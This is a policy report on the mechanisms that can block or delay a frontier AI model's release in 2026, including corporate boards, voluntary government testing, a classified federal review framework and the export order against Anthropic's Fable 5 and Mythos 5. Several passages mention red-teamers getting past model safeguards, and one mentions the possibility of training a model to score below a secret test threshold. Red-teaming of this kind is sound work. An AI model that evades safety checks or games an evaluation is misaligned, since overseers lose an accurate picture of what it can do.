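### Google DeepMind and xAI

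Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has a publicly known counterpart to OpenAI's committee. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which Alphabet owns. The 2025 version of its safety framework allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The framework does not name this internal body. Google's management and Alphabet's board rank above it, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the shareholder votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google, after years of talks, had turned down DeepMind's proposal for a separate legal structure that would have given it more independence.

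xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and has long controlled most of its votes, so a director who wanted to stop a Grok model would probably need Musk's agreement. At the May trial OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee critical of OpenAI, to concede that its approach to safety was better than xAI's. She called this her "speculative opinion", and it is thin evidence about how xAI makes decisions. Directors at either parent company may have questioned or delayed a launch in private.

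### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a Deployment Safety Board, which they set up to review new models before release. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. The two companies do not seem to have published the agreement behind the board.

The board's best-known failure came in late 2022, when Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4 the board had not yet reviewed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it. Campbell gave the same account under oath in May 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026). She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she was concerned that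 the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Microsoft's admission makes the basic facts fairly certain. A partner with its own copy of a model can release it to users while the developer is still deciding whether to do so, and a joint board can prevent this only if both companies submit their release plans to it. Kokotajlo also said the board took no action after it found out.

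OpenAI's framework now leaves launch reviews to OpenAI's own bodies, and the company's accounts of the Astra launch do not mention the joint board. The board may still meet privately, but there is no public sign that a launch depends on it.

### Cloud hosts and investors

A cloud company can refuse to offer a model to its customers, but this rarely blocks a release because the developer can usually sell the model directly or through another host. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also sells it directly. A host could do far more damage by cutting off the computers a model runs on, but it would lose a very large customer and might breach its contract. Google and xAI run their models largely in their own data centres, so an outside host has less power over them. The contracts are mostly private, and a host could have delayed a launch without anyone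 outside the two companies knowing.

Investors often have less formal power than their stakes suggest. The OpenAI nonprofit held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, yet it alone appoints the directors, and the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue any other shares that can vote to elect them. The California agreement does not describe the nonprofit's power to remove directors as exclusive, so other stockholders may share it. Court filings reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes or board seats.

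Investors can make a delay expensive by declining to put in more money or by selling their shares. They could do the same to slow a company they thought reckless, but they usually profit from launches. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

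## Government testing before release, by agreement

Government testers often get access to a frontier model before customers do, because developers agree to provide it. In the United States, this testing is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does this work, but neither body can forbid a release.

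### What CAISI and the British institute do

CAISI works through agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026.

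Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Developers often provide a version with reduced safeguards or none, so that officials can also test what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. A test of the ordinary version mostly measures how well the model refuses.

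By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The count probably includes tests after launch, and NIST doesn't say how many evaluations led a company to change or delay a model. The stated aim is "voluntary product improvements". A developer told of a serious weakness may fix it, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway.

The public usually can't tell which of these happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for transparency about the testing, and that some frontier companies had no agreement.

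The British institute also depends on developers for access and has no statutory power over them. In 2024 it worked with CAISI's predecessor to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. The American testers got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The model had been on sale for about a month when the two institutes published this result in November. The arrangement did not require Anthropic to wait, and weak safeguards were normal for models at that time.

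Testers may have more influence than their formal powers suggest, because other officials can act on their findings. CAISI is in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the June export control directive against Anthropic. A developer deciding whether to ignore a bad test result has to consider who else in the government will hear about it.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

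The executive order of 2 June added a second process, with different agencies in charge. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build it in consultation with several others, including NIST. The section instructs only agencies, so it imposes no duty on developers.

Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", with the NSA's director making the determination. It is slightly unclear whether the director decides only the threshold or also which models meet it. The law firm Ropes & Gray takes the director to have the final word on designation, which is probably how it works in practice. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its result without seeing the test.

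The clause covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would fall outside it. Ropes & Gray also points out that the public can't comment on classified criteria, as it usually can on federal standards, and that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on the subject, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

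Clause 3(b) describes the voluntary framework in three parts. Under 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The clause sets no deadline for an answer.

Under section 3(b)(ii) of the order, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". A one-week review would therefore be consistent with the text. The public may have to wait longer than the partners, and the order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) also describes government access first, then a narrow release to partners, then perhaps release to everyone else. Press accounts often shorten the provision to 30 days before release, which readers will take to mean public release.

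Under section 3(b)(iii), developers and the government select these partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might benefit from covered models. Early access is commercially valuable, and Ropes & Gray warns that the arrangement could create a tier of favoured companies.

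The disclaimer in clause 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement, and a later section preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. The clause therefore does not forbid the export controls that followed ten days later, because the Commerce Department was using a different power. The controls do fit poorly with the clause's spirit, and the Center for American Progress calls them a "stark contradiction" of it.

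### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The new approach was first tested before the framework existed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and that Altman had met with the White House in early June. On 12 June the government issued its directive against Anthropic, so OpenAI made its final launch plans knowing that a competitor had just lost two products.

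On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials, citing security concerns, had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request together with the National Cyber Director's office. It may have followed the order's general idea, but it did not follow the procedure, because section 3 gives the heads of these offices only a consulting role and the agencies in charge still had five weeks to finish the framework.

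The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts of who chose them differ. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. Axios reported that the government had approved them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, says Altman told staff in a memo that the administration would approve customers case by case. The memo is probably the more reliable account, since Altman was explaining to employees why their launch had changed, although it reached the public second-hand.

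In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 rollout to trusted partners* also reports that OpenAI expressed reservations about government preview requirements.

OpenAI said on the day of the preview that officials supported a broader launch soon, unless the extra testing raised concerns. Axios reported the "green light" on 8 July. If clearance came that day, the restriction lasted about 12 days. A delay this short does little harm to a large company, so OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence of what a developer would do if officials asked for a six-month delay.

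### The unpublished August framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The administration also decided to keep the framework private, although it is unclassified, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the text, quotes one official's explanation in its *Complaint* (2026): "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

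On 4 August the White House went through the framework with staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It is unclear how much the companies already knew about it. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported before the meeting that those companies and Meta had yet to see details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, offers a likely explanation, which is that companies had sent back edits to a draft and then saw the final version at the August meeting. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so some participating companies have since had to rely largely on memory.

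Outsiders know the terms only through unnamed people who attended these discussions. Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026), from the day of the meeting, has the most detail. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks", but defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This should make the tests more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the tests reveal.

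| | Executive Order 14409 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Exempt |
| Officials involved | NSA director determines coverage | Officials from several offices review the model |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30-day review, with access limits and logs |
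| Power to refuse a release | None | None reported |

The two definitions of a covered model are hard to reconcile. A company could in principle pass or fail the NSA's cyber test, but "national security risks" might include almost anything officials worry about. In September, one of Axios' sources summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". That may be workable for three or four leading developers who talk to officials every week, but it is much less useful to a company just behind them.

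Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, independently confirmed the exemption for open weights with three people familiar with the policy. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the policy to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

The administration has not disclosed which companies have joined the framework or whether joining requires a signature. Attending the August meeting does not show that a company agreed to the terms, and the five public CAISI agreements are separate documents. Protect Democracy, a plaintiff, also alleges that the government has never identified a statutory basis for the framework. The order cites only the president's general authority under the Constitution and laws, which is consistent with that claim.

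In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to score below a known threshold. That reasoning does not seem to cover the rules on confidentiality or how a company applies. Protect Democracy asked only for unclassified material of this kind.

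The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions it left open. Protect Democracy had reached an agreement with the government in September over its request for records, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents. There is no sign that the administration had released the framework's text by early December.

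### The autumn launches

Outsiders know far less about how the government handled launches after August. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the obvious candidate for review because of its Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced preliminary evidence for that rating only 16 days before the September launch, though officials may have had access to the model before then. Axios' September article cites the release as a reason for better incident reporting and does not mention a government clearance.

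Google and Anthropic also released models that autumn, but no public account of their launches seems to describe a government request like the one OpenAI received in June or a "green light" like the one in July. The best-documented delays of the period, to GPT-6.1 Astra in September and to Anthropic's latest model in November, came from the companies' own safety concerns.

This silence has at least two possible explanations. Officials may have reviewed the models quickly and found nothing that justified a restriction, in which case the framework worked roughly as the order intended. Or they may have negotiated changes in private. Protect Democracy alleges "on information and belief" that the government applies its review afresh to each new model, a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff thinks the claim is true but can't yet prove it. Without seeing the framework or a list of reviews, outsiders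 can't tell how often the government has asked for a delay since GPT-5.6.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics and defenders of the arrangement agree on most of these facts but disagree about how much a legal right to refuse protects a company when the government can hurt it in other ways.

The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps reinforce each other. In its view, the export controls implicitly threatened every other developer, so the government no longer needs a formal power to refuse a release. The government can simply ask, because companies will remember what happened to Anthropic. The article adds that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which gave competitors another reason to avoid a conflict.

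Its author, Adam Conner, objects to a president having the power to restrict models without rules for its use, not to government restrictions as such. The article allows that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a temporary power of this kind. Without rules, the administration could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart, or hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner does not claim that either has happened.

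Conner later asked in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose pre-launch access to American models, at least until the US government has finished with them. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

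The counterargument is that no company was legally bound. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 restriction as voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasts this with the position of Anthropic, which disputed its order but had to take its models offline. The Congressional Research Service says the executive order stops short of formal licensing. It is also concerned that major developers could decline to take part, leaving gaps in the government's knowledge.

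The reply seems right about the law, and nothing reported about the framework changes that. But it doesn't settle whether OpenAI could safely have refused. OpenAI's description of its cooperation as voluntary is weak evidence, because a developer that wants good relations with the government has good reason to say so. Conner is also inferring OpenAI's motives. Altman clearly disliked the delay, but he might have accepted it even without the Anthropic case, since it was short and he had been discussing the model with officials for weeks.

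Ropes & Gray suggested a less dramatic mechanism in June, before the GPT-5.6 request. Voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry joins, and a company that stays out may look careless to customers, investors or a court. This could happen without any threat from the administration, though more slowly. Four or five months of mostly secret practice is too little to show whether it has begun.

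A developer that declined a review and launched anyway would provide much better evidence, but no such case is publicly known. The term "de facto licensing" may make the process sound more orderly than it is. An ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria, gives reasons for its decisions and allows some form of appeal. Unlike a licence applicant, a developer under the present arrangement has a right to refuse review, but if it feels unable to use that right, it has none of the applicant's protections. Protect Democracy writes that "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

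### The March launch under the framework

The hypothetical developer wants to launch its model, which has serious hacking ability, on 1 March 2027. It plans to host the model and give a few trusted partners access from 15 February, so a full 30-day government review would have to begin by 16 January. The company would first need to know whether the model is covered, and it should probably ask in December because the order sets no deadline for an answer. If it skips the partner stage, the order gives no clear start date for the review, though counting back 30 days from the public launch would give 30 January.

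A company that officials left out of the August meeting may never have seen the terms it is deciding whether to accept, and it may also struggle to find out whom to ask. The Commerce Department has named CAISI as the industry's main point of contact, but the NSA determines which models are covered, and in September Axios' sources still didn't know how a company should approach the government. OpenAI or Anthropic could call someone they had met in August.

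If officials test the model and are worried by what they find, they can ask the developer to improve its safeguards, delay the launch, or release the model first to a list of approved customers. If that preview began on 1 March and lasted as long as OpenAI's, the public launch would come around 13 March. The developer can refuse and launch on 1 March without violating the order. But its lawyers would have to advise it about the risk from export controls, and that risk could well persuade it to accept a short delay.

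If the developer intends to publish the weights, the model would be exempt from the framework, however good it was at hacking, unless officials have extended the framework by then. The exemption may exist because open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones, but publishing the weights is also the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The developer could still volunteer the model for testing by CAISI, but would have to do so before 1 March for the results to make any difference.

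## The 2026 export control order against two Anthropic models

Developers have reason to take the threat of export controls seriously. In June 2026, the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models with a private letter, under rules written mainly for goods, software and technical data that cross borders. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

### Three days on the market

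Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company said officials had also approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

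Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both this account and the company's. Anthropic may have had only hours to decide, because Dawn's report seems to date the administration's first contact to Friday 12 June, the day of the order.

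Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. The letter required the company, until further notice, to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night and left its older models running.

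If officials had approved the launch, their approval protected the company for three days. Testing a model with the government beforehand evidently does not guarantee that a developer will avoid a later order, even when the tests go well.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. It usually publishes rules that list the controlled items, which companies check before shipping. But BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect immediately, with no published rule or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent such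 letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop sales to particular customers in China, and the government keeps the letters private.

The June letter covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States, to whom it applied through the rule on "deemed exports". Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, an American firm that shows controlled designs to a French engineer in California is treated as having exported them to France.

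A foreign person here means someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a colleague on a work visa could not have.

In principle, then, Anthropic could have kept serving citizens and permanent residents inside the country, but it couldn't tell which users they were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their immigration status.

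Business customers made this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a customer's foreign employees might reach a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent that passes requests to it. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but by its own account it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and BIS would have had to approve each application.

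Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since a worldwide outage draws more attention than a partial one. But the company received the order on a Friday evening, under threat of prosecution, and it is hard to see what else its lawyers could have advised.

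The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could keep the models from some of the researchers best able to fix the problem. Glasswing's partners also lost access to Mythos 5, which they had been using to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

In his letter, Lutnick cited as the legal ground the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He gave almost no facts and did not explain how those users would do so, and Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Sacks argued publicly for the order, saying that a credible partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the bypass, that the bypass could turn the model into something like a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had put its consumer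 product ahead of safety.

In July a House committee asked the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done this evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing body.

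His answer is a little awkward for the government, because Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a gap, and CAISI may have tested the original ones only after the order. But the public has nothing in CAISI's own words, only Anthropic's summary of its opinion and Kessler's summary of an evaluation.

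Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern may explain the order better than a faulty safeguard does, because an export control is better suited to addressing it. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass.

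Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the bypass exposed nothing unique to its new models. It later found in tests that several weaker models could produce the same results, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order deprived foreign militaries of little. The tests were Anthropic's own, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had publicly sided with it within two days of the order.

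Anthropic's broader objection was that no developer could meet the standard the order implied. It suspects that nobody can yet make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, and said that recalling models over narrow ones would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a good argument against a rule that tolerates no bypass, but a weaker one against an official who thinks Mythos 5 is unusually dangerous and therefore needs unusually good protection. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a harsher version of this point from Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release".

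Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a statute giving the government the power to block unsafe models, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at the company in particular or came from extreme caution about national security, and the public evidence doesn't show which it was.

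### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later met Lutnick. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the government's security concerns, but neither side published criteria for deciding when it had done so.

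On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. He named the institutions in an annex and extended the permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls stayed in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could check the institutions on the list but could not check Fable 5's users. OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6 the same day.

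Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give anyone access, but it said it was still coordinating with the government over which further partners should get Mythos 5, so officials kept some say over access after giving up legal control.

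Anthropic had made one technical change. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, at the price of flagging more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also made four commitments about its future conduct:

- When a new model substantially advances capabilities that matter to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. Its own staff will help them.
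- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for testing and security across the industry.

Anthropic did not promise to wait for permission, or even for the test results, and it set no minimum period for the tests. It described the commitments as partly continuing nearly two years of work with the government. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick described a potentially wider commitment. He wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. According to DW, his final letter also recorded a promise to detect and address security risks proactively.

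Other developers can learn little from this episode about how to get an order lifted. The new classifier may have satisfied the officials, or they may have cared more about the commitments, or they may have wanted to end an embarrassing dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) mentions critics who found the process behind the reversal opaque. It also notes that the sudden loss of the models reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology.

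### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law applies fairly naturally to model weights. If Anthropic sent a copy abroad or let a foreign employee open the files, it would transfer the technology itself. But an ordinary user works remotely and receives only the model's answers.

BIS had long treated this kind of remote use as outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website when the order was issued. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

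Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible government reply that access to a model might amount to a slow release of its technology. A rival laboratory can put a very large number of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing the program a deemed export, it is difficult to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

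Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so some of a model's answers, such as help in building a regulated hacking tool, might themselves count as exports. This could justify requiring Anthropic to block those answers to foreigners. But the argument fits Lutnick's letter poorly, because the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The government would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak for anything less than a full ban, and Anthropic disputed that.

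Another problem is that Lutnick required a licence worldwide but relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in named countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the regulation so broadly. Lutnick's other authority was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. According to an expert cited by Dawn, the department had never used that section before.

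Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on 15 June, before the letter's text was public. Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay, both written later with the text available, expressed more doubt. On balance, the order looks vulnerable to legal challenge where it treated remote use as an export, and much less so where it covered the weights.

### Notice, evidence and the courts

A doubtful order can still work if nobody can challenge it in time. Anthropic had no legal right to advance notice. Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not require formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Stopping a model worldwide can therefore require agreement from fewer departments than licensing its export to a single customer.

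The BIS regulation also sets no standard of proof. It requires the bureau to find "an unacceptable risk" of diversion, but not to show the company any evidence. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what facts supported the finding, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler's testimony a month later covered only some of these questions.

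Companies can usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. But the U.S. Code exempts most export control functions from that Act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions made under an earlier law with a similar exemption as "final and unreviewable".

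That goes slightly too far today, because a company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a Chinese textile company's claim that the department had exceeded its powers, but held that only an extreme error by the agency would be enough. The argument that remote use is not an export might or might not meet that standard.

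One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The American company had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

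Anthropic was not a party to that case. It was already fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's actions, but here it chose to negotiate. It was losing business every day, was preparing to list its shares, and got its models back in less time than most lawsuits take to reach a first hearing. Other developers would probably make the same choice, in which case the weakest parts of the legal theory may never come before a judge.

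### How far another letter could reach

BIS could probably send such a letter before a launch. The regulation covers specific exports that a company has yet to make, whether or not the product is already on sale. Kessler came close to saying so when asked about a laboratory that declined to follow the voluntary path in Executive Order 14409. He said that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread and that developers now knew this, S&P Global reported.

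If officials heard in February 2027 about the invented developer's model and its hacking ability, they could require a licence before any foreign person gets access. A developer with no way to check nationality would then have to cancel the March launch. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the June order "the mandatory preclearance regime" that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier. That description is close to accurate for a developer that has received a letter, but it overstates the law because any other developer can still launch without asking anyone.

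The letter would work only if officials knew about the model, and it would not stop the developer's American staff from using it internally. A letter worded like the June one would also not cover a service offered only to citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. With a few months to prepare, the developer could ask each user for proof of status and open a smaller, domestic service on 1 March. That might suit a defence agency contract, but it would be a poor way to sell a consumer product, and business customers would have to stop their foreign colleagues from using it. Even the institutions that Lutnick approved on 26 June needed an exemption for their foreign employees.

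If the developer publishes the weights instead, timing matters much more, because the regulations generally exclude software that is already public. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion because so many people had access to Fable 5, but that seems a stretch, since the company never released the model's weights. The argument is much stronger for weights that anyone can download. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far stayed outside export restrictions. A letter that arrived after 1 March would probably not legally restrict the published weights.

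In February the weights would still be private, and putting them online would give foreigners everywhere access to them. BIS could plausibly argue that this needs a licence. The developer could reply that the exclusion exists to protect publishing, and that a licence requirement would violate its First Amendment right to free speech. No court has decided that question for model weights.

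## What other federal powers can and cannot stop

Officials would need a power other than export controls to stop a model offered only to Americans, and Congress has not created one for AI models.

### Why no agency approves models

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. The regulators of medicines and aircraft can regulate AI in the products they oversee, but no statute directs an agency to decide whether a general-purpose model may go on sale. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that NIST, CAISI's parent body, can only write technical standards and cannot enforce them.

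An agency could look for the power to halt a release in an older statute, but two Supreme Court decisions have made this harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general clause of the Clean Air Act to push power companies away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a question of such economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

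Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could require approval for frontier models. They think requiring approval would be sound policy, so they had good reason to look hard for an existing power to require it.

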